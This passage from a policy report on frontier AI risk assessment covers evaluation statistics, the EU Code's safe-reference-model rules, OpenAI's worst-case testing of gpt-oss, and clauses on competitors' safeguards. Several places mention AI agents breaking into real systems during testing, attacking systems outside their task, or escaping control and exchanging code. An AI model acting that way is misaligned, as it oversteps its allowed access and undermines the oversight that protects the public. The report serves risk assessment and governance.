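The 2.7 comes from combining the two factor-of-two uncertainties: exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)²)) ≈ 2.7. For more complicated calculations, assessors can use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from its range, and records the results. Anterola and colleagues recommend this but have not yet done it for their cyber estimate.

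The assessor could then write: "We expect about 3 successful attacks a year with the candidate (95% range 1.1 to 8), compared with 0.5 without it. Our estimate of the rise in success comes from tests, and our estimate of the rise in attempts comes from expert judgement." The last sentence matters because more testing could reduce the uncertainty about the rise in success but not about the rise in attempts.

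For a narrower claim about capability, the assessor compares the interval with the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points.

| 95% interval for the candidate's gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −3 to +3 points | No meaningful increase |
| +1 to +4 points | A real increase, but smaller than the margin |
| +6 to +14 points | A meaningful increase |
| −2 to +12 points | Inconclusive |

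An inconclusive result is often reported as "no significant difference", which readers can easily mistake for evidence of safety. A small number of runs can mislead them in the same way. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate in the simulated network attack as below 5% because the model completed none of its 10 runs. But a model with a true success rate of 25% would fail all 10 runs about 6% of the time. The assessors would need 59 runs without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

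The opposite mistake is to treat one success as proof of a large change. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, and they require the lower end of its confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run doesn't trigger them. But with the interval they chose, one success always puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement doesn't prevent this. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, a model would need at least 3 successes in 10 runs.

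Whether to treat an inconclusive result as an increase depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the increase is real, M the cost of missing it and S the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. Acting as if the increase is real has the lower expected cost when:

p > S / (S + M)

If missing a real increase would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should act once the probability of a real increase is above about 5%. The case for caution is strongest when the harm would be severe, the candidate model is close to a threshold, or the developer can't reverse the release, as with open weights. It is weaker when the developer can start with a few monitored users and keep testing.

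Developers already do this in some cases. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability although the company said it lacked definitive evidence, as Anterola and colleagues note. Anthropic also appears to have raised a risk rating because of uncertainty. It rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low in July 2026, but by September it rated the risk from misalignment as low. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed its assessment to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cyber evaluations.

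Counting inconclusive results as an increase might stop every release, because developers can almost never rule out a small increase in a rare event. Setting a realistic margin avoids much of this problem, because the developer then has to rule out only increases that would matter. The rule also gives developers a reason to run better tests. If inconclusive results counted as no increase, a developer could pass by running a small, noisy test.

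When a developer takes precautions after an inconclusive result, its report should describe the increase as possible, not measured. Otherwise, someone assessing the next model may use the increase as a baseline figure.

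## Relying on the assessment of an earlier model

A full risk assessment is slow and expensive, so a developer that has completed one may want to rely on it for its next model. The argument has two premises: the earlier model's risk was acceptable, and the new model is no more dangerous. If R is a model's risk and L is the highest acceptable risk, then:

R(new model) ≤ R(earlier model) ≤ L

The logic is valid, but both premises are uncertain. If a developer is 95% sure of each premise and the two are independent, it can be only about 90% sure that both are true. The first premise can also become false after the assessment, for example if attackers find a way around the earlier model's safeguards.

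Appendix 2 of the EU Code of Practice sets conditions for using this argument. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which concerns the *systemic risks* of the most advanced models. Developers must consider at least four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

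Appendix 2 applies to one risk at a time, so a new model may rely on an earlier assessment for biological weapons but need its own for cyberattacks. The comparison is also between single versions of models, so clearing a version without web access does not clear a version of the same model that has web access.

### What qualifies as a safe reference model

The earlier model must meet three conditions:

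1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the Code's full assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable and sent a report on it, called a *Model Report*, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. The developer has enough information about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

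A developer automatically meets the information condition for its own models. It meets the condition for another company's model only if it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. A start-up that can access a competitor's model only through a paid service would therefore struggle to use that model as its reference.

The exception for older models is lenient. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already on the market when the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, so each could serve as a reference for its own developer without a full assessment under the Code. The third condition rules out an older model only if there are grounds for concern, so a little-tested model may pass more easily than one in which testers found problems.

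Safety engineers usually ask for more than an earlier assessment. According to *Use of reference system*, a set of course notes, a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. France's GAME rule for trams and metros similarly requires a record of safe operation.

The exception has a practical justification. No model had completed the Code's assessment when the Code appeared, so developers would otherwise have started with no references. The exception should also matter less as models improve, because few leading models will score as low as one from mid-2025. But the Code sets no expiry date for it. The European Commission says models released before 2 August 2025 must comply with the AI Act by 2 August 2027, which should force developers to assess the old models they still offer. A developer that withdraws its old reference before then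 may never have to assess it.

### Three tests for the new model

The Code calls a new model *similarly safe or safer* if it passes three tests against the reference.

One test for relying on the earlier assessment is that the developer, after working out how the new model could cause harm, does not reasonably foresee any scenario materially different from the reference model's. Cedar, the invented model that could correct people during live experiments, would probably fail this test despite its lower benchmark scores.

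The developer must also run light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk. The new model's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor increase in ability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. The benchmarks must be state of the art, so a saturated one should not qualify, and the developer must run them with strong elicitation.

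The developer must also know of no difference between the models in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased. The weakness of this test is that a developer that investigates less will know of fewer differences. A developer that runs only ability benchmarks, for example, will learn little about a model's tendencies, such as whether it attacks systems outside its task.

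The developer must allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin" when judging the scores, the known differences and its information about the reference model. The Code doesn't give a number for this margin or for what counts as a negligible error.

### A large model and its smaller siblings

Developers often release a large model together with smaller, cheaper ones. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The speaker says that if the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it will have very little left to do specifically for those two models.

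This is a sensible use of the argument because the developer can concentrate on the model most likely to be dangerous. The developer still has to check each sibling, as this invented family of models shows.

| | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Biology | 52% | 46% | 28% |
| Cyber | 45% | 50% | 20% |
| Safeguards | Filters | The same filters | None |

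Suppose Large has passed a full assessment. The developer can probably rely on that assessment for Medium's biological risk. But Medium scores 5 points higher than Large on the cyber benchmark, perhaps because the developer trained it mainly for programming. Medium therefore needs its own assessment for cyberattacks unless the developer can show that the increase is immaterial.

Small scores much lower than Large but has no filters. If the filters reduce the share of biology tasks on which Large gives useful help from 52% to 10%, Small's 28% is nearly three times as high. The developer would have to show that Small is safe without filters, and can't use Large's assessment to do so.

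Anthropic could rule out a need for stronger safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4 but not for Claude Opus 4. In such a case, a developer can't conclude that the smaller model's risk is acceptable just because the larger model's is, since the larger model's risk may be acceptable only with safeguards that the smaller one lacks.

Small size can also create a new scenario. A model that is cheap enough to use for writing millions of personal messages, or that runs on a phone without supervision, may be useful for manipulation in ways that a larger model in the same family is not.

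### What the developer no longer has to do

| Usual requirement | When the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| A new Model Report every six months for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the status covers every identified risk |
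| A public summary of the Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| A public summary of the developer's safety framework, where needed | Not required if all its models have the status |

A smaller sibling isn't one of the developer's most capable models, so the six-month exemption makes little difference to it. The exemption from external evaluation matters more, because outside evaluators often find things that a developer's benchmarks don't, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards. Without outside evaluators, the developer is less likely to learn of a difference between the two models that would make the new one fail.

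The developer still has to identify the new model's risks, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain how both models meet the conditions in Appendix 2 and why no external evaluator took part. Because the developer may not have to publish even a summary, outsiders may never learn that it relied on an earlier model's assessment to bring the new model to market.

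The AI Office can check the claim. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, however, the office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those prove insufficient.

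The AI Office does not appear to have issued guidance on Appendix 2 itself. In October 2026, it reported on a workshop about how to score the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). Stricter requirements could make outside evaluations more reliable, but if they also make evaluators scarcer, developers will have more reason to seek the exemption. Guidance on acceptable benchmarks and margins would help. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are already hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

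### Why identical models can fail

Requiring every score to be no higher than the earlier model's is reasonable because an average could hide a large rise in one dangerous ability. But scores vary by chance, so the more benchmarks a developer runs, the more likely the new model is to score higher on at least one.

Suppose a developer compares two identical models on ten independent benchmarks. On each, the new model has about a 50% chance of scoring no higher than the reference, ignoring ties. Its chance of scoring no higher on all ten is:

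0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The developer could allow for chance by letting the new model exceed the reference by an amount that an identical model would exceed only 5% of the time. The chance of passing all ten is then:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Even with this allowance, four in ten identical models fail. The rule also penalises developers who run more benchmarks, since an identical model would pass both benchmarks about 90% of the time if tested on only two.

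A wider allowance would fix that problem but create a worse one, because more capable models would pass more often. Suppose each benchmark has 200 tasks and the two models get different results on 30% of them. The standard error of the paired difference is then about 3.9 percentage points, so an allowance that identical models exceed 5% of the time is 6.4 points. To let identical models pass all ten benchmarks 95% of the time, the developer would have to widen it to about 10 points. A model that is really 5 points better on a benchmark would then pass that benchmark about 90% of the time.

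Small tests make this worse, because an allowance based on chance grows as the test gets noisier, so developers benefit from measuring imprecisely. With 20 tasks, the 5% allowance is about 20 points, and a model that is really 15 points better would pass roughly 70% of the time.

### Setting a non-inferiority margin

A *non-inferiority margin* is based on how large an increase would matter, not on how noisy the test is. Such margins are common in clinical trials, where researchers may want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the standard one. They set the margin before the trial as the largest acceptable loss of benefit, and the new treatment passes only if the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.

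In a comparison of models, "inferior" means more dangerous. The new model passes if:

observed increase + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left-hand side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. Noise makes this test harder to pass. With a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 3.9, even a model that scored the same as the reference would fail, because the upper end would be 6.4 points.

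The developer therefore needs enough tasks. If the models differ on a share d of the tasks and the margin is m, the number needed is roughly:

n = (1.645 + z)² × d / m²

Here z depends on how often identical models should pass. If an identical model should have an 80% chance of passing one benchmark, z is 0.84 and the developer needs about 740 tasks. If it should have an 80% chance of passing all ten, it must pass each one about 98% of the time, so z rises to 2.01 and the developer needs about 1,600 tasks per benchmark. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of tasks needed.

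The table shows how often different models would pass all ten benchmarks. The first two rules use 200 tasks per benchmark, and the non-inferiority test uses 1,600 with a 5-point margin.

| New model's true ability | No allowance | 5% allowance for chance | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse on all ten | 36% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Equal on all ten | 0.1% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 points better on one, equal on nine | 0.02% | 40% | 4% |
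| 5 points better on all ten | nearly 0% | 1% | nearly 0% |

The third row shows the most worrying case, a model that has improved at one dangerous skill and nothing else. Under the 5% allowance, it passes 40% of the time, not much less often than an identical model. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the larger tests. The 5% allowance would also work well with 1,600 tasks, but only the non-inferiority test requires the developer to run that many.

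This method also seems to fit the Code best. Treating any increase that might be due to chance as "negligible" would make increases easier to dismiss when measurements are less certain, whereas the Code lists measurement error as a reason for a wider safety margin. The provision for minor increases lets developers set a margin above zero, provided they can show that an increase of that size wouldn't materially raise the risk.

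The size of the margin should depend on how far the reference model scored below the level of concern. Suppose the level of concern is a score of 60% and a measurement could be wrong by 10 points. If the reference model scored 30%, a 5-point margin is harmless. If it scored 47%, a new model within a 5-point margin could have a true score as high as 62%, so the margin should be less than 3 points. A margin chosen after the developer has seen the scores is useless, since the developer can always choose one just wide enough for the new model to fall within it.

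### Whether a cleared model can become a reference

Suppose model A has passed a full assessment, and its developer has cleared model B by comparing it with A. The developer now wants to clear model C by comparing it with B. Appendix 2 doesn't state whether this is allowed.

A reference must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" unless it predates the Code. B's developer could argue that B meets this requirement because the developer identified B's risks, found them acceptable, sent in a Model Report and did everything else the Code required for B. But under the Code, a cleared model that later loses its status still has "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process to complete, so if B skipped such parts, it has not completed the full process.

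The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code by its ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose. Here, the ordinary meaning is arguable, but the surrounding text counts against using B. The purpose does too, because C would be two steps away from any model that an external evaluator had to examine. The better reading is that the developer must compare C with A, or first complete the parts of B's assessment that it skipped, so it should keep A available for testing.

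A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if an incident gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questioning doesn't disqualify a model by itself, but the companies' answers could provide grounds for doing so.

The developer then has six months to find another suitable reference for the cleared model or to complete everything it skipped. That is a long time if the reference has turned out to be dangerous, because the cleared model may have the same fault. Other parts of the Code reduce this problem. A serious incident involving the reference or another similar model can oblige the developer to update the cleared model's report within a reasonable time. If the developer no longer finds the cleared model's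 risks acceptable, it must act, withdrawing the model if necessary.

### Anthropic's trigger for a new assessment

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that description if automated tests in relevant areas indicated at least four times the *effective compute*, or if six months of further training and better elicitation had accumulated.

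Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. If a developer doubles the computation and finds a method that needs half the computation for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. At the illustrative rate of 9-fold growth a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would be reached first.

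This rule allowed much larger increases than the Code does. A model with three times the effective compute of its predecessor could be clearly better at dangerous tasks without triggering a new assessment. Under the Code, its higher scores would normally rule out the exemptions. The rule also focused on ability, so it could miss a change in a model's tendencies.

However, it was clearer than the Code that a new model should be compared with the last fully assessed model. If each new model had twice the effective compute of the one before, the second model after a full assessment would have four times as much as the assessed model and would need a new assessment.

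Anthropic still compares new models with earlier ones. For example, it judged Claude Opus 5.5's research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1. Under Appendix 2, a model "slightly above" its reference could qualify only if the developer showed that the difference was within a negligible error or didn't materially increase the risk.

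## Comparing with models that other developers have released

A developer can also compare its new model with other companies' models to decide whether to release it or how well to protect it. OpenAI made such a comparison in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Several developers have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's model has similar abilities and weaker protection.

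### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, so testing gpt-oss only in the form OpenAI planned to release would have revealed little about its risk. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. A version OpenAI had modified scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

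*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI estimated the worst an attacker could do with the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The company made unreleased versions that did not refuse requests and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computation but could not train a similar model from scratch.

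OpenAI had two questions that need different baselines: whether attackers could raise the model to the High level, at which the company's policy requires safeguards, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

To assess whether the modified versions of gpt-oss reached the High level, OpenAI compared them with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. In biology, modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's three other tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models were about equal on average.

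In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. This result doesn't show which model is more capable, but it supports the claim that both were well below High. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

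OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, on its own biology tests. A modified version of gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and not clearly different from any of the three on the long-answer questions. But both the modified and unmodified versions did significantly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench, which covers 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that are not available online.

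| Baseline | Result for gpt-oss | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Lower on most tests, about equal on SecureBio's | The model is probably below High, even after an attacker modifies it |
| Other open-weight models | Similar on most biology tests, better on one | The release adds little to what people can already download |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding errors in protocols | The model still lacks some of the skill of a trained scientist |
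| o4-mini, a smaller closed model | Similar in biology and in general ability | Removing some biology data from gpt-oss's training made little difference |

OpenAI needed to compare gpt-oss with both o3 and other open models. If gpt-oss had matched o3 while every other open model was far weaker, it would still have been below the High threshold, but its release would have given people a new ability that no company could monitor or withdraw. If other open models had already been far above High, gpt-oss could have been dangerous while adding almost nothing to what people could already do.

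The comparison with open models was unequal because OpenAI did not modify the other models or give them the same tools. This probably made gpt-oss's lead look larger than it was, so the small leads OpenAI found are good evidence that the real ones were small too.

A bigger problem is how much weight to give each test. OpenAI concluded that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This count treats the tests as equally important, but TroubleshootingBench may be closer than the others to the practical problems that stop a novice, and models can't have memorised its procedures from the internet. The lead gpt-oss has on that test therefore deserves more attention than it gets in a simple count.

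The comparison was also incomplete. On SecureBio's tests, modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access, but developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking too late for SecureBio to include them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that scores also don't measure how easy each model is to run or modify.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High. The results contributed to the decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues considered the marginal risk small, but warned developers to weigh absolute risk too, in case a series of small advances eventually reached a dangerous level.

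They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. Developers of closed models would then have to decide whether to keep safeguards that an attacker could avoid by downloading an open model.

### Clauses about competitors' safeguards

Williams and colleagues found that six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies in October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models.

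| Company | Version | How a competitor's model could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | The company might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The company could adjust its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | The company may adjust security levels if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
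| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | Other models may form part of the baseline for measuring uplift |

For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a competitor's model can have an effect earlier in the process. If the baseline includes that model, the company's own model may never cross the threshold that would require it to add safeguards. The result may be the same as relaxing the safeguards, but the company has no change to announce.

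These clauses became broader over time. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic adopted the wider clause in October 2024. In exchange, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to reduce that risk. The first versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies had no such clause.

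OpenAI attached the most detailed conditions. Before it relaxes a safeguard, it must:

- rigorously confirm that the competitor's model has the dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information that supports this claim.

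Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared. Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition for outsiders, because it lets them challenge the decision. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models when it makes ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. That part of the policy doesn't repeat the conditions above, so OpenAI could arguably accept weaker safeguards for a new model without announcing it.

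The clause also covers models that a competitor has developed but not released. An ordinary attacker can't use an unreleased model, so its existence is no reason to weaken safeguards against misuse. OpenAI would have to rely on its condition about overall risk to rule out weakening them in such a case.

Companies may have changed these clauses since October 2025. Anthropic, for example, has rewritten its policy and now commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk.

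OpenAI's clause appears to remain in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company does not appear to have published its planned rewrite. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was also working on a framework for the evidence it should have before it continues training a leading model.

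OpenAI may have less freedom to use the clause than its wording suggests. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework's test for accepting a risk doesn't mention competitors, so if OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because a competitor had none, it would still have to show that its own model's risk was acceptable.

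### The case for relaxing safeguards

If a company offers a closed model with strict filters and another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, an attacker who can't get past the filters can download the open model instead. The filters then prevent few attacks, but they still cost money and may block some legitimate researchers. Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that lowering its own safeguards in such a situation would add little risk. OpenAI similarly argued that a competitor's release limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk.

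Competition gives companies another reason, though Williams and colleagues note that none of the policies states it openly. Safeguards take time and money, so a careful company may lose business to a careless one. But a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and strong safeguards can prepare a company for future regulation.

Other industries rarely accept this kind of argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer parallel in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But unlike AI companies, those laboratories are under strict regulatory oversight.

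Williams and colleagues divide the argument into three steps. The company must show that the other model is dangerous enough to cross the threshold, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that total risk would not meaningfully rise if the company lowered its own safeguards.

### Is the other model as capable?

A company can easily overestimate a competitor's model, especially if it relies on published scores. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

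Uncertainty about a company's own model is a reason to keep safeguards, because the model may be more dangerous than it seems. Uncertainty about a competitor's model is also a reason to keep them, because that model may be less dangerous than it seems. A company that wants to relax its safeguards therefore needs a non-inferiority test that runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. It has to show that the competitor's model is not meaningfully less capable than its own:

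(competitor's score − own score) − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

Suppose the competitor's model scores 61% on a biology test and the company's own model scores 60%. If the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points, the lower limit on the difference is 1 − 6.4 = −5.4 points. With a margin of 5 points, the company has not shown that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, even though the competitor's model scored higher.

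The company also has to make this comparison separately for each dangerous ability, since a match in general ability would not justify weaker biological safeguards.

A common measure could make it easier to compare different companies' models, but none of the obvious candidates works well yet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's proposal in December to base shared capability limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

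The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap persists, a leading closed model will usually have no open equivalent when it comes out, but may have one within a year. The argument would then apply mostly to older models.

### Are its safeguards weaker?

A company can also underestimate a competitor's safeguards. It may get harmful answers from the competitor's model and conclude that the safeguards are weak, without knowing that the competitor monitors accounts and would have banned a real attacker after a few more questions. Competitors often keep such measures secret, and two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

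According to InfoCom, OpenAI gave its suspension of training and evaluation of its most capable models as an example of a decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. If OpenAI doesn't know other laboratories' standards, it would struggle to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor's safeguards are weaker, as its clause requires.

The comparison is much easier if the competitor's model has open weights. Anyone can test it, and users can remove its refusals or run it without filters, so the company doesn't have to guess what hidden safeguards it has. The company only has to check whether the developer left dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and whether that made the model less dangerous.

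Even with good information, a company that wants to save money has a reason to judge its competitor harshly. Williams and colleagues warn that bias and competitive pressure can lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate other companies'. An outside evaluator, such as a government institute with access to both models, would be a better judge.

### Would total risk stay the same?

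A competitor's dangerous model makes a company's safeguards pointless only if every attacker would use the competitor's model. Suppose each attacker has a 10% chance of success with an unprotected model and a 1% chance with the company's filtered one. If some attackers would use the competitor's unprotected model and the rest would use the company's model with or without filters, the filters reduce the second group's chance of success from 10% to 1%.

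| Attackers who would use the competitor's model | Expected successes with the company's filters | Expected successes without them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 40 | 4.6 | 10 |

If all 100 attackers would use the competitor's model, removing the filters doesn't change the number of successful attacks, but if only 40 would, that number more than doubles.

Williams and colleagues say attackers might not switch to the other model because they don't know it can help them or because they find it hard to use. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but may be harder from a closed model to an open one, which attackers would have to run themselves. This complicates the comparison for the companies, because they can check the abilities and safeguards of open models more reliably than those of closed ones.

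**Harm can grow with the number of users.** The argument about switching applies only to people who go looking for a dangerous model, not to accidents such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or worsening a user's mental illness. Suppose a competitor's model seriously harms 5 in every million users each year and has 20 million users, so it harms 100 people. The company's model harms 1 in a million but has 100 million users, so it also harms 100. If the company relaxes its safeguards and its rate rises to 4 in a million, its model will harm 400 people. The total rises from 200 to 500, even though the company's safeguards are still better than its competitor's.

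OpenAI's clause covers only biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement risks, so it would not apply to medical advice. But accidents can also happen in the areas it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real systems during testing. A company's own agents are no less likely to do this because a competitor's agents are poorly controlled.

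Each additional poorly protected model also raises the risk of losing control of a model altogether. If one such model has a 1% chance of causing this, two independent ones have a chance of about 2%, and five about 4.9%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

**Attackers can combine models.** Suppose an attack has two stages, and two models have opposite strengths.

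| | First stage | Second stage | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor's model | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Company's model | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Best model for each stage | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Each model alone gives an attacker a 16% chance of success, so they would appear equally dangerous in a test of the whole attack. As long as the company's safeguards work, an attacker has to use the competitor's model for both stages. If the company removes the safeguards, the attacker can use each model for the stage it does best, and the chance of success rises fourfold. Assessors would have to test the two models together as well as separately to detect this increase.

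The companies also don't define how much extra risk they would accept. Anthropic's clause referred to a "small" increase and OpenAI's to one that isn't meaningful, but Williams and colleagues point out that a company needs a definition before it can decide which safeguards to reduce and by how much. Small increases can also add up if companies accept them repeatedly.

If two companies both lack safeguards, each can correctly claim that adding its own would achieve little because attackers would use the other's model. Yet they could prevent many attacks if both added safeguards. Anthropic's promise to press for regulation is relevant because a rule for everyone would remove this excuse. The common standards that OpenAI proposed in December would have a similar effect, but according to InfoCom, OpenAI left open how to enforce them.

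Courts may also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some countries would still hold all the owners liable. A company that weakened an existing safeguard would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

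### Security and the EU Code

The argument is more convincing for *security*, which here means protecting a model's weights from theft. If anyone can download an equally capable open model, a thief gains little by stealing a closed one. The EU Code of Practice appears to accept this reasoning in Commitment 6, which covers security. Williams and colleagues read the commitment as allowing a company to assess its security risks relative to open models.

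The three steps are easier in this case. The company can test the open model fully, and it doesn't need to assess the security of that model's weights because they are already public. A theft also doesn't expose the company's ordinary users to a less protected product. But the company still has to check each dangerous ability separately, and a thief could benefit from combining the stolen model with an open one that has different strengths.

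The clause in Google DeepMind's policy is broader than this because it refers to publicly available models with weaker security, which could include a competitor's closed model that people can use only through a service. Weak security means that someone might steal that model's weights, but until that happens, Google DeepMind's own weights would still be valuable to a thief.

Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the Code allows the same comparison for *safety* measures, such as filters and refusals, which come under Commitment 5. A company that wants to relax these measures can't rely on the Code's rules on safe reference models, because a competitor's dangerous model with weak safeguards would not qualify as one.

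## Small permitted increases that add up

When developers compare each new model with the best models already available (a moving baseline), small increases in risk can add up even if every comparison is accurate. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, describes how each release can look safe on its own while the total risk from AI becomes unacceptable. This can happen because each developer has to justify only the latest small increase, so no one has to justify the total increase since the start.

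Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use, so readers often can't tell whether a policy allows this drift. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers:

1. state whether their baseline includes modern AI;
2. be more open about the factors that affect risk;
3. prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

A developer can follow the first recommendation by adding a sentence to its policy, but that only makes drift easier to notice. The third is much harder to follow, because no developer controls the total.

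### How 10% steps compound

Suppose a rule lets each release be up to 10% riskier than the one before, and developers use the full allowance every time. After eight releases, the risk is about 2.1 times the original level (1.1⁸), although no single assessment shows a rise of more than 10%.

When there are several developers, the result depends on whose model each one uses as the baseline. The table assumes that each developer releases two models a year and that the releases are evenly spaced.

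| Developers and baseline | Risk of the newest model after 1 year | After 4 years |
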